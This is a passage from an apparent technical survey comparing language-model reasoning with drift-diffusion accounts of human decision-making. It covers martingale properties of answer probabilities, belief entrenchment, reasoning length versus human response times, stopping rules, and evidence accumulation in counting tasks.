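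p_k = Σ P(c) · P(A, given the first k tokens and c)

= the expected value of p_{k+1}

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and P(c) is the probability that the model writes c. If the next hundred tokens tended to push the model toward A, the continuations sampled now would already include that push, and p_k would already be higher.

The proof requires the model to sample the original text and the continuations in the same way, and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues made sure it did. Sampling error doesn't bias the average, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many samples. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove the same result for the probability that the final answer will be correct. They point out that the result holds whether further reasoning helps or harms, so a flat average doesn't mean that the reasoning does nothing.

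### Sorting texts by how they end

Suppose the probability of A starts at 0.5, moves to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, and then goes to 1 or 0 when the model answers A or B. Out of 100 texts, 50 reach 0.9, and 45 of those end in A. The other 50 fall to 0.1, and 5 of those end in A. After the first move, the 50 texts that end in A have an average probability of (45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 50 = 0.82.

| Average probability of A | Start | Middle | End |
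|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Texts that end in A | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Texts that end in B | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0 |

The process has no tendency toward either answer. The apparent drift in the lower two rows toward the answer the model gives comes entirely from sorting the texts by that answer.

The same thing happens to the decision variable x itself. Consider the runs that end at the upper threshold in a drift-diffusion process with no drift, s = 1 and thresholds at ±a, where a = 1.5. Their average x initially rises at s²/a, or 0.67 per unit of time, which is faster than the real drift of 0.5 in the first worked case.

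Sorting also complicates claims about overthinking, where a model reasons its way out of a correct answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call a text an "escape" if the right answer leads at the start but not at the end, and suggest that these cases are informative about overthinking. But if a model starts with a 0.9 probability of answering correctly, and further reasoning does no harm on average, about one text in ten will still end wrong.

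The martingale property also limits how much the estimate can move. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, show that the squared changes add up, on average, to V(1 − V), where V is the starting probability. In the example, the first change contributes 0.4² = 0.16 and the second contributes 0.09 on average, for a total of 0.25, or 0.5 × 0.5. A path that moves by 0.1 at a time would take 25 steps on average to reach this total, travelling a distance of 2.5 to end up 0.5 from where it began. So a rollout estimate that changes gradually must also backtrack a lot, unless its small rises come with a risk of large falls.

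### The ideal observer

An ideal observer of the moving dots, who knows that the drift is equally likely to be +v or −v, has log odds of 2vx/s² in favour of "right". This observer's belief is also a martingale when we average over both possible directions. The argument is the same, with the true direction in place of the model's final answer.

The belief drifts only when we consider trials with the same true direction. If the dots move right, x rises by v per unit of time on average, so the log odds of "right" rise by 2v²/s². If the dots move left, the log odds fall at the same rate. With v = 0.5 and s = 1, that rate is 0.5 per unit of time. After one unit, the average belief in "right" is about 0.60 when the dots move right and 0.40 when they move left.

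Fixing the correct answer doesn't make a rollout estimate drift, though, because the estimate forecasts the model's own answer, not a fact about the world, and the proof applies to each question separately. Similarly, when a drift-diffusion decider faces an item with a known drift, its chance of eventually reaching the correct threshold doesn't rise or fall on average, even while x moves steadily toward that threshold.

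To find a drift rate, researchers therefore need a direct readout, such as the score gap under forced answering. They should group the texts by something the language model's sampling can't affect, such as the correct answer or the strength of the evidence in the prompt. When they fit the drift-diffusion model, they should treat the language model's choice as an outcome to predict, and not use it to decide which direction counts as positive.

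Even when a probability is a martingale, its log odds, the scale of the score gap, may not be. Averaged over both possible truths, the ideal observer's log odds change at a rate of (2p − 1) × 2v²/s², where p is the current belief in "right". With the same v and s, that rate is zero at p = 0.5 and 0.4 per unit at p = 0.9. So the leading answer's lead in log odds tends to grow even for an unbiased observer.

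### Why forced answers escape the proof

A forced answer shows what answer the model would give if it stopped at that point. Stopping now and stopping a little later are different events, so the later probability, averaged over possible continuations, need not equal the earlier one. If the model finishes a calculation between the two points, its forced answer may improve in every continuation.

Zhou and colleagues derive how much drift to expect. At any point, the rollout probability of a correct answer minus its forced-answer probability equals the average change still to come in the forced-answer probability. This explains why Qwen3-32B got a sum from Wang and Zhu wrong when forced to answer, even though all eight continuations from that point were right. The forced-answer probability still had almost its whole rise from 0 to 1 to make.

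Zhou and colleagues found that forced answers drifted toward the correct answer, but that averaging over only the unfinished texts hid the drift. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on maths problems and forced an answer every 512 tokens. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the unfinished texts fell by 8.3 points for the smaller model and 4.4 for the larger, because the texts that had finished and left the group were mostly correct. When they compared the same texts at the start and end of each interval, accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points for the smaller model and 20.0 for the larger.

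Forced answers can also drift from correct to incorrect. At 379 points where the smaller model's forced answer was correct, fresh continuations were 3.6 percentage points less accurate on average. Accuracy could only fall, because choosing only correct forced answers set it at 100%. The losses came from a few problems, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the right answer.

At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence that claimed there was an earlier error and presented a wrong answer as correct. Immediately afterwards, the forced answer was right in only 32% of cases, yet 94% of continuations still ended correctly, about the same as without the sentence. The forced answer's accuracy therefore drifted upward by about 61 points as the model continued. In a drift-diffusion process, a burst of misleading evidence shifts x permanently, and only further evidence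 can offset it. The model may have gathered that evidence by rechecking its work. Alternatively, the forced answer may have simply copied the last answer named in the text, in which case the inserted sentence barely affected whatever determines the final choice.

An answer's probability can drift even when the model does no reasoning between answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible. Averaged over sampled sequences, its probabilities for the next answer shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. The martingale proof doesn't apply here either, because each probability is for the next answer rather than a fixed final one.

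The unusual prompt may have caused much of this shift. On one set of common-sense questions, the model's accuracy was 50% when it was told to answer repeatedly and 78% when it was asked an ordinary question. Adding five answers that the model had given to the ordinary question brought accuracy back to 78% and removed most of the drift.

### Are a model's changes of mind predictable?

An ideal observer's next change of belief is unpredictable on average, so researchers can test a model's written reasoning by checking whether its changes of belief are predictable. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and used a paper's abstract and reviews to decide whether a machine-learning conference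 should accept it.

The models reasoned step by step, and a separate judge, usually GPT-4o, read the steps. After each one, it gave the probability that a stated answer, such as "yes", was correct. He and colleagues treated this number as the model's expressed belief and fitted

change in belief = β₁ × belief before + β₀ + error

The slope β₁, called the Martingale Score, is zero if the belief is a martingale. A positive slope means beliefs above the average tend to rise further than beliefs below it, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

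The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and system prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.103, a belief of 0.8 gains about 0.06 more in one step than a belief of 0.2. The effect can build up over a long text because the slope applies to each step. The slopes measure the size of the predictable movement, not its share of all movement.

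DeepSeek R1 showed the least entrenchment. He et al. also had two copies of a model debate each other, and none of the slopes in debates on forecasts differed reliably from zero. In forecasting, larger scores went with less accurate predictions, but the team found no such link for paper decisions.

All three negative slopes came from paper decisions where the system prompt told the model to argue only for its existing view. He et al. had expected that prompt to produce the most entrenchment, so the score doesn't always measure what its name suggests.

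Taken at face value, positive slopes are evidence against unbiased accumulation. The drift in the drift-diffusion equation doesn't depend on x, but here whichever answer is ahead seems to gain further support. A model that writes its own evidence could easily behave this way, by writing arguments for whichever answer is already ahead.

But a process with no such bias can also produce positive slopes. If the drift rate varies between questions, successive steps are correlated, as in the comparison of layers, so x partly predicts its next change. An ideal observer would account for this variation when converting x into a probability, and the slope would disappear. A positive slope may therefore come from converting evidence into probability poorly, rather than from a bias in how evidence accumulates.

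The judge may also convert text into probabilities poorly. In the earlier example, suppose it is too cautious and gives A a probability of 0.7 when the true figure is 0.9, and 0.3 when the true figure is 0.1. Its probability will then rise by an average of 0.2 from 0.7 and fall by an average of 0.2 from 0.3. This gives a slope of 1, although the underlying probability is a martingale.

The judge also saw all the steps at once, including the conclusion, although its instructions were to rate each step using only that step and the ones before it. If knowing the conclusion pulls the early ratings even slightly toward it, those ratings will predict the later changes. This is a milder form of the effect of sorting by outcome.

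He and colleagues checked the judge against other models and two people, whose ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. This agreement can't rule out a shared tendency to be cautious or to look ahead. They also ran every model except Gemini at a temperature of 0.1, where sampling is nearly deterministic. At that setting, a model may be heading for one answer from the start, even though a reader only gradually finds out which.

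Random error in the ratings pushes the slope down, so it can't explain the positive slopes. Sampling error similarly makes successive changes in a rollout estimate look negatively correlated. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational agent with noisy measurements and got a slope of −0.035. Using each agent's previous belief to correct for the noise brought the slope to 0.002. Rollout estimates need the same correction. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, estimates from 16 continuations would give a slope of about −0.11 even if the real slope were zero.

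Akke and colleagues then gave five leading models real experimental results, in tasks such as designing proteins and choosing reaction conditions. After the correction, the slopes were negative at every step. The models overreacted to new data instead of holding on to their earlier views, even when the prompt gave them the full chemical background. Here the evidence came from outside the model, as in the dots task, and the judge read the reasoning for one step at a time. The models and tasks also differed, so it isn't clear which change reversed the sign.

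## Does the length of a model's reasoning behave like a human response time?

If the length of a model's written reasoning behaves like a response time, it should increase when the evidence gets weaker. Raising the threshold should increase both length and accuracy.

### Seven kinds of problem

The best-known comparison is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems: arithmetic in digits and in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning, and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They timed the people but counted the models' tokens, because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on how much reasoning it does (MIT News,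 *The cost of thinking*).

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, within one kind of problem, the correlation between people's response times and the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 0.57. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives the range as 0.34 to 0.89. Between kinds of problem, the correlation was 0.97. People's response times and models' reasoning were both shortest for arithmetic and longest for ARC.

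The correlation of 0.97 is less informative than the correlation of 0.57. It compares one average per kind of problem, and almost any measure of effort would rank ARC puzzles above simple sums. The correlation of 0.57 means that reasoning length accounts for roughly a third of the variance in people's average times on problems of the same kind.

Some of that could come from reading, which the drift-diffusion model counts as non-decision time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares people and models on choosing between hypotheses. In that study, longer items took people more time, with a correlation of 0.67. The link between human time and reasoning length remained clear for GPT-OSS-120B after controlling for item length.

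Hu and Wang summarise the dispute over the MIT result. Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car, and argued that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is worth explaining even if the mechanisms differ. Vankov and colleagues suspected that models had simply learned how long their answers should look, and cited lengthy reasoning about 2 + 2. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) also calls the correlation between length and complexity brittle.

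To test whether longer reasoning was mere verbosity, Hu and Wang compared how much GPT-OSS models wrote on easier and harder types of sum, such as those with two numbers and those with three. The models wrote more on the harder type in 47 of 48 comparisons. This is good evidence that length follows the structure of the problem, but it gives little support to drift-diffusion, because a third number adds a step to the calculation without making the evidence noisier.

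Very hard problems are also a difficulty for the comparison. In the drift-diffusion model, the mean decision time is longest, at a²/s², when the drift is zero, which corresponds to the hardest problems. But *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work by Shojaee and colleagues in which models' reasoning effort collapsed when the problems got hard.

### Close comparisons

Davidson's own experiment looks much more like the dots task. Each of 1,854 people saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Both options were visible from the start, and Davidson set the difficulty in advance by varying how offensive the language in each post was. When the language in the two posts was equally offensive, the drift rate should have been close to zero.

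People took 31% longer on matched pairs than on the others, and the models' reasoning was 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) longer. Human times and reasoning lengths had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93 across the 28 combinations of language, depending on the model. Leaving out the matched pairs lowered this only to 0.72 to 0.88. For individual decisions, the correlation was 0.15 to 0.19.

That last figure is consistent with the drift-diffusion model, in which decision times vary widely even when the choice is the same. With zero drift, their standard deviation is 82% of their mean, so one decider facing the same pair twice would often take twice as long on one occasion as on the other.

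The drift-diffusion model also links these increases to how consistently each decider chooses. Dividing the mean time at zero drift by the mean time at drift v gives

k / tanh(k), where k = va/s²

and k also fixes the probability of choosing the favoured option. Suppose matched pairs have no drift and all the reasoning counts as decision time. Gemini's 51% increase then implies that, over repeated runs, it would pick the same post in a typical unmatched pair about 93% of the time. For Qwen, the figure is above 99.9%. Researchers could check this by running each model many times on the same pairs, without any human data.

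Davidson offers an explanation that doesn't involve accumulating evidence. A decision-maker can look first at the most important feature, here the slur, and consider other features only if the first doesn't separate the posts. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning mentioned replies and like counts more often when both posts contained the same slur. This suggests that Gemini checks more features in close cases, whereas the drift-diffusion model describes repeated noisy sampling of the same evidence.

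### Wrong answers to the same problem

Comparing response times for right and wrong answers across different questions is misleading, because harder questions take longer and produce more errors. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on surgery questions it answered correctly and 2.5 seconds on those it got wrong, but difficulty alone could explain the difference.

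Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, held the problem fixed. Wang reanalysed three of the MIT group's tasks, with six reasoning models, using a regression of the form

log t = β × correct + (a constant for each problem) + error

Here t is the time or the number of tokens, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The constants absorb the average difficulty of each problem, so β compares right and wrong attempts at the same one. Converted to percentages, the separate estimates for people and models are:

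| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | Right attempts 27% longer | Wrong attempts 26% longer |
| Intuitive reasoning | Right attempts 11% longer (could be chance) | Wrong attempts 39% longer |
| Relational reasoning | Right attempts 52% longer | Right attempts 36% longer |

The basic drift-diffusion model, with an unbiased start and one drift rate per problem, predicts no difference anywhere in this table. People and language models both deviate from this prediction, and on two of the tasks they deviate in opposite directions.

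Relational reasoning is the only one of the three tasks with two possible answers, as the drift-diffusion model requires, but the language models' result there is uncertain. Each model made only 5 to 8 errors. When Wang fitted people and models together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' wrong attempts were estimated to be about 65% longer instead of shorter. ARC provides far more errors (Qwen-QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 puzzles wrong), but solvers must construct a whole grid, so there is no single wrong answer for evidence to favour.

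The extended drift-diffusion model can produce the slow errors. Each language model answered each problem once, so Wang was comparing models that solved a problem with models that failed it. If a problem is hard for a language model, that model has a lower drift rate on it and will take longer and fail more often. Wang would have seen the same result even if, on repeated runs, each model's errors were no slower than its correct answers.

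Repeated runs on the same problem also seem to show slow errors. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Shrivastava and colleagues on the AIME 2025 maths competition. In 72% of the problems that had both right and wrong sampled answers, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. This would happen if the drift rate varied from run to run, perhaps because some runs start with a better approach.

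Differences in caution between people could explain why their errors are fast. Suppose half of a group has a threshold of 1 and half has a threshold of 2, with v = 0.5 and s = 1 for everyone. Each person's errors and correct answers take equally long on average. But the less cautious half answers faster and makes most of the errors, so across the group, errors average 1.6 units and correct answers 2.1. Wang's data don't identify the participants, so the regression can't control for these differences.

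Wrong attempts may also have been shorter because people gave up, and the ARC records offer some support for this. Among people's wrong attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Adjusting for the number of edits roughly halved the time gap between right and wrong attempts. The gap was also widest on the hardest puzzles, where right attempts lasted 38% longer than wrong ones, compared with 14% on the easiest. In ordinary laboratory tasks, errors on hard items tend to be slower than correct answers.

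A drift-diffusion decider has no way to give up. Wang suggests a different stopping rule, under which the decider continues as long as

expected improvement from one more step > cost of that step

Under this rule, an attempt ends when one answer has a strong lead or when further progress seems unlikely. Wang proposes that people abandon some problems early because they no longer expect progress, while the models continue searching as though it were still worthwhile.

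However, some of the models' extra text is repetition rather than search, which makes the text longer without adding evidence. On relational reasoning, wrong attempts repeated their own five-word sequences 7.4 percentage points more often than right attempts of the same length.

### What a higher threshold should have done

Ratcliff and McKoon raised people's thresholds by asking them to be accurate. The nearest equivalent for a reasoning model is an effort setting. Hu and Wang ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high effort on six of the MIT group's seven tasks, leaving out ARC.

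If the setting controlled a threshold, it should lengthen hard items proportionally more than easy ones. With s = 1, doubling the threshold from 1.5 to 3 has these effects:

| Drift rate | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 0.75 → 1.5 | 99.8% → almost 100% |
| 0.25 (hard) | 2.2 → 7.6 | 68% → 82% |

At the higher threshold, the easy item takes twice as long with almost no gain in accuracy, while the hard item takes three and a half times as long and gains 14 percentage points. The correlation with human times should barely change, though, because the hard items take longest at either threshold.

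The correlation is what Hu and Wang chiefly measured, and it did not change. After a standard transformation that makes correlations easier to average, the mean was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. They read this stability as a sign that the match with people is built in during training. But an unchanged correlation is also roughly what a working threshold would give, so it can't tell the two apart. (Their statistical tests for a difference were inconclusive as well, with Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43.)

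The lengths and accuracies are more useful, and they suggest that the effort setting did not raise a threshold. On arithmetic, the models wrote almost the same number of tokens at high effort as at low. The differences were somewhat larger on tasks with longer reasoning, but still small compared with the differences between tasks, and accuracy hardly changed. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as a ceiling on length. In the drift-diffusion model, such a ceiling would be a deadline, which affects only the decisions that would have run past it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* also found the control less direct than it appears, so it measured the tokens each model actually used.

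The experiment therefore leaves open whether these models have a threshold. A stronger test would use a setting that does change the length of the reasoning, then check whether reasoning on hard problems lengthens by a larger factor than reasoning on easy ones. Wang proposes assigning token budgets at random and sampling each model repeatedly on the same problem. That would show how much extra computation helps, but a budget is again a deadline, so it wouldn't test for a threshold.

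Hu and Wang do have other evidence that training shapes the length of models' reasoning. In earlier work by Hu, models trained to imitate stronger models' reasoning texts still wrote at length, but the length of their reasoning had an average correlation of only 0.34 with human response times, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

### What ends the reasoning

A reasoning model stops when it picks a special token that closes the reasoning. No separate part of the program compares the lead of one answer with a threshold. Let q_n be the probability of the closing token at position n, if the reasoning has not ended before. Then

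P(length = n) = q_n × (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_{n−1})

If q_n were always 0.001, the texts would average 1,000 tokens and their lengths would have a long right tail, regardless of how the answer developed. A long tail in reasoning lengths is therefore weak evidence for drift-diffusion. If q_n instead stayed near zero until the score gap reached some level and then jumped close to one, that level would effectively be a threshold.

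Researchers could test which is closer to the truth by recording the score gap under forced answering and the closing token's probability at the same points. If there were a threshold, that probability would rise steeply at the same gap on easy and hard problems. Researchers would also need many sampled runs per problem to study the distribution of lengths. Hu and Wang always took the most probable token, and Wang's data contain one answer per model and problem, so neither has a distribution to fit.

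The existing evidence is less direct and concerns how long models keep writing after they could have answered correctly. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a model derived the right answer to a maths problem in 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. For all three models they tested, more than half of the samples contained such surplus steps.

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically. They sampled 16 reasoning texts per question from six models, cut each text at many points, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 percentage points below that peak.

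The 9-point loss probably overstates the harm, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. If a model's true accuracy were 80% at each of 32 cuts, about the average number for these texts, the highest of the 32 estimates would still be around 97%. That would look like a loss of 17 points even though accuracy had not changed.

Continuing past the first correct answer is compatible with a threshold, since a small lead may be far below the level needed to stop. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on questions with images, stopping at the first point where the forced answer was right scored nearly 10 points higher than the models' normal behaviour. But this rule requires knowing the right answer, and it would improve even a drift-diffusion decider that was working properly. The decider in the first worked case is right 82% of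 the time, but its balance is on the correct side of zero at some moment in practically every run, so someone who knew the answer could stop it then and score almost 100%.

Caldarella and colleagues argue that the lost correct answers were more than lucky guesses. Models went from right to wrong on 24% of free-form questions but only 11% of multiple-choice ones, though lucky guesses should be more common when there are few options.

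A high threshold should make answers more accurate, but Guan and colleagues found that later steps mostly left accuracy unchanged. The surplus was largest on the MATH problems, at 79% of the tokens, although accuracy there fell by less than 2 points from its peak. In this respect, the models look unlike efficient accumulators. If they stop at a threshold, it is often far higher than accuracy requires.

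Huang and colleagues argue that models can stop reasoning at the right point, but that ordinary sampling hides this ability. They built a search that extends several candidate texts at once and keeps those with the highest average log probability per token. On 100 maths problems, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% while cutting its reasoning from about 3,100 tokens to 2,200. When the token that ends the reasoning appeared among the candidates, the search usually ranked it first. But the ranking reflects how probable the whole text is, not how far one answer leads another. The shorter texts also depend on the search, not just the model.

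### Thresholds added from outside

Engineers have good reason to add their own stopping rule. The simplest kind measures the model's current preference with a probe or a forced answer and ends the reasoning once one answer reaches a probability of, say, 95%. With two possible answers, this means stopping when the score gap reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Guan and colleagues list rules based on answer probes, confidence, entropy and internal states, among others.

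They also compared the best possible results from three strategies: deciding in advance whether to reason at all, setting a token limit for each question, and choosing a stopping point for each text. The third did best, which resembles Wald's advantage over a fixed deadline. But that ordering was guaranteed, because a rule that can choose any stopping point for each text can always stop at the token limit. The ideal rules also used the measured accuracy at every cut, which wouldn't be available in practice.

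Sampling a model repeatedly can come even closer to Wald's sequential test. A program runs the model on the same question repeatedly, counts how often it gives each of two answers, and stops when one leads by a set number. If each run is right 60% of the time, a required lead of 3 gives the right answer 77% of the time, after 8.1 runs on average. A majority vote over 9 runs is right 73% of the time. If each run is right only 40% of the time, the same sequential test settles on the wrong answer 77% of the time. The drift-diffusion assumptions hold almost perfectly here, since the runs are independent and have a constant chance of favouring each answer. But the program keeps the running balance between the answers, and a single run could reach its answer by any process.

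*Thinker-DDM* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a redefined drift-diffusion process to translation with large language models, to imitate how human translators decide with limited resources. The method beat its baselines in both high-resource and low-resource translation. Na and colleagues added the process themselves, so the improvement shows that it is a useful way to organise translation but leaves open how the underlying model chooses its words.

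Wald's inspector could test a batch of shells without assuming that the shells weighed evidence. Similarly, a stopping threshold added to a model works whenever the quantity it is applied to carries information about the right answer, whether or not the model itself weighs evidence. If the model already stopped at the same threshold on that quantity, the added rule would trigger at the same moment and save no tokens. So when an added rule saves many tokens without reducing accuracy, the model must have been continuing after the evidence was sufficient, either because its own threshold is higher or because its stopping doesn't depend on the evidence.

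## Do models add up evidence as an accumulator would?

When a model reasons in text, it writes most of its own evidence, so experimenters can't easily tell how well it adds that evidence up. They can instead supply the evidence themselves, piece by piece, and measure how much each piece affects the answer. In the drift-diffusion model, early and late evidence should count equally until x reaches a threshold.

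### One letter at a time

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested this with a letter-counting game. A model sees one letter per turn of a conversation, for 20, 40 or 60 turns, and then says which of two target letters came up more often. A running count solves the task exactly:

z_i = z_{i−1} + x_i

Here x_i is +1 if letter i is one target, −1 if it is the other and 0 if it is neither. The sign of the final count gives the answer.

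The seven models tested use at most 12 billion parameters per token, so the results may not hold for the largest systems. In the standard condition, each sequence had 40 letters, 22 for one target and 18 for the other. Other conditions, with 200 sequences each, changed the length, the margin or the share of irrelevant letters. The experimenters filled in "WAIT" as the model's response to every letter but the last, which makes this a fixed-deadline task. After the last letter, the model either answered at once or reasoned in writing first.

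Direct answers were poor. Xue and colleagues scored each one by the negative log of the probability the model gave to the right letter. A guesser who gives each letter a probability of one half scores ln 2, or 0.69. The average over the seven models stayed near that level and was worse in all but the two conditions with the widest margins. The models may still have been right more than half the time, because the score penalises confident errors heavily. A model that is right 60% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.9 scores 0.98.

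Scores fell as the sequences got longer, whereas an accumulator's scores should rise. The targets split about 55 to 45 in all these conditions, so the winning margin grew from 2 letters in 20 to 6 in 60. If each letter added independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the count, an accumulator's accuracy would rise from 67% to 78%.

### The weight of each position

To find out which letters the answers depended on, Xue and colleagues fitted a regression for each model and condition:

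y = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_T x_T + error

where y is the final score gap between the two targets, and w_i is how far a target letter at position i moves that gap. (The fit includes a small penalty on large weights.) Correct counting gives every position the same weight.

In direct answers, the weights had a small peak at the start, stayed low through most of the sequence and rose steeply at the end. A threshold would instead give early letters more weight, because letters that arrive after x has reached it have no effect. A leaky accumulator, in which the balance decays as new evidence comes in, would produce the rise. If it decays with a time constant of 10 letters, a letter 20 places before the last counts 14% as much as the last one. Leak alone wouldn't produce the small peak at the start. Xue and colleagues also point out that the weights would look the same whether a model loses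 early letters or never gave them much weight, so they don't treat the weights as a measurement of leak.

Written reasoning improved the scores at every length and margin and made the weights nearly uniform. A perfect accumulator would produce these results, but so would any other method that counts correctly, such as counting all the A's, then all the B's, and comparing the totals.

The reasoning texts look like recounting. In the examples Xue and colleagues analysed, the model went back over the letters in order, wrote down intermediate counts and sometimes rechecked them. When it answered, its attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last ones, but some attention went to the counts it had written. Xue and colleagues chose these texts as illustrations and report that most of the others they inspected were similar.

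### Why recounting is not a threshold process

In all seven models, the reasoning got much longer as the number of letters increased. It got only slightly shorter as the margin widened, and its length hardly changed when irrelevant letters were mixed in.

A threshold process would stop once one letter was far enough ahead, however many letters remained. Suppose a model rereads the list and stops when one letter leads by 4, and each letter is drawn independently with the 55 to 45 odds stated in the prompt. It would read about 12 letters of a 20-letter list on average, and about 15 letters of a list of 40 or 60. Going from 20 letters to 60 would add about three letters to the reading, whereas a full recount would take three times as long.

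The weak effect of the margin is less informative, because a model with a threshold would also show only a small effect. With 40 letters and a required lead of 4, it would read about 15 letters before stopping at a 52.5–47.5 split and about 13 at 60–40. The case against a threshold therefore depends mainly on the effect of list length. That effect may be partly due to the prompt, which told the models to count how many times each target appeared.

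In a second experiment, the models could answer early. They played ten games of 20 letters in one conversation, always without written reasoning, and learned after each game only whether they had been right. They answered before the last letter in only about 12% of games. In the games without irrelevant letters, the targets always split 11 to 9. Stopping at a lead of 4 would have ended about 55% of those games early, and at a lead of 6 about 10%. So the models may have had a very high threshold, or they may have waited by default and occasionally answered early for no good reason. Comparing the lead at each early answer with the leads at which they kept waiting would help distinguish these explanations.

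When the models answered directly, their scores fell over the ten games while their choices became more confident. The last letter's weight grew (p = 0.002 after correcting for tests at 20 positions), and the weights over the rest of the sequence stayed low. The conversation got longer with every game, so the length of the text, rather than the feedback, could be the cause.

### Is there a hidden running count?

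A model that gives poor direct answers could still keep a running count internally and fail to use it. Xue and colleagues did not look for such a count in their models' internal states, but two other studies of counting did.

Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, asked models to count records scattered through a long text. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, a linear regression on its internal states explained 91% of the variance in how many records it had passed. But the states for neighbouring numbers overlapped so much that a simple classifier identified the exact number only 46% of the time. When the model listed the records in written reasoning, the same kind of classifier was right 98% of the time.

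The rough count in the direct condition doesn't seem to control the answer. Pushing the internal state along the direction the regression found didn't reliably raise or lower the reported count, though this test used only ten prompts per model. But disabling 32 attention heads that attend from the answer position to the records changed Qwen's answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. This suggests that the model gathers the records when it answers, instead of using a running total.

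Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, used long strings of identical items and found better evidence that models carry a count forward. In six open models, editing the count readable at the final token did not change the answer. But when they replaced the internal states of the last few items with states from a different string, the models carried that string's count forward.

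Even so, the errors don't look like accumulated noise. If every item added independent noise to a running total, accuracy would fall slowly, and it would take about 26 times as many items to go from 80% exact answers to 20%. In the models Dai and Fan tested, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% when the string grew by only a tenth of the length the model could still count. Some wrong answers were off by exactly 100, as if the model had lost a digit.

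Written reasoning didn't help here. Dai and Fan ran 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in how far they could count was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. They suggest that a written count helps only when the model can tie it to a place in the text. Xue and colleagues numbered every turn, but a string of identical items has no such markers.

### Choosing which evidence to collect

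In all these tasks the experimenter decides what the model sees, but in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models choose which evidence to sample. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red or green equally often. In each round, up to three buttons are unavailable, and the player presses one of the rest. After 2 to 15 rounds, the player names the biased button. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and language models played a text version in 36 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

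Each press gives the kind of evidence that Wald's test adds up. A red result adds ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 to the log odds for that button, and a green one subtracts 1.61, so one green nearly cancels three reds. A player who samples and chooses optimally wins 68% of games, while people won about 61%.

Guiomar and colleagues divided each player's shortfall into a loss from poor sampling, meaning pressing the wrong buttons, and a loss from drawing the wrong conclusion from what the player saw. People lost 1.5 percentage points to poor sampling and 5.8 to wrong conclusions. Eight models at high reasoning effort lost more to poor sampling (5.1 points) than to wrong conclusions (2.9). Compared with low effort, high effort reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 points, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0.

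To explain these differences, they fitted a behavioural model that takes a weighted sum of the results, with weights set by a memory parameter β. When β is 0, every result counts fully. When β is positive, a result from k rounds ago is multiplied by exp(−βk), so older results count less. When β is negative, a result k rounds after the first is multiplied by exp(−|β|k), so the earliest results count most.

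The probability of naming a button is then proportional to

(bias toward the button) × exp(κ × its weighted evidence)

The sharpness κ determines how closely the choice follows the evidence. If the evidence makes one button four times as likely as another, a player with κ = 1.7 names it about 11 times as often as the other, and a player with κ = 0.25 only 1.4 times as often. The bias acts like a shifted starting point in the drift-diffusion model, and is 0.25 for each button when the player has no preference. Another parameter measures the tendency to press the same button again.

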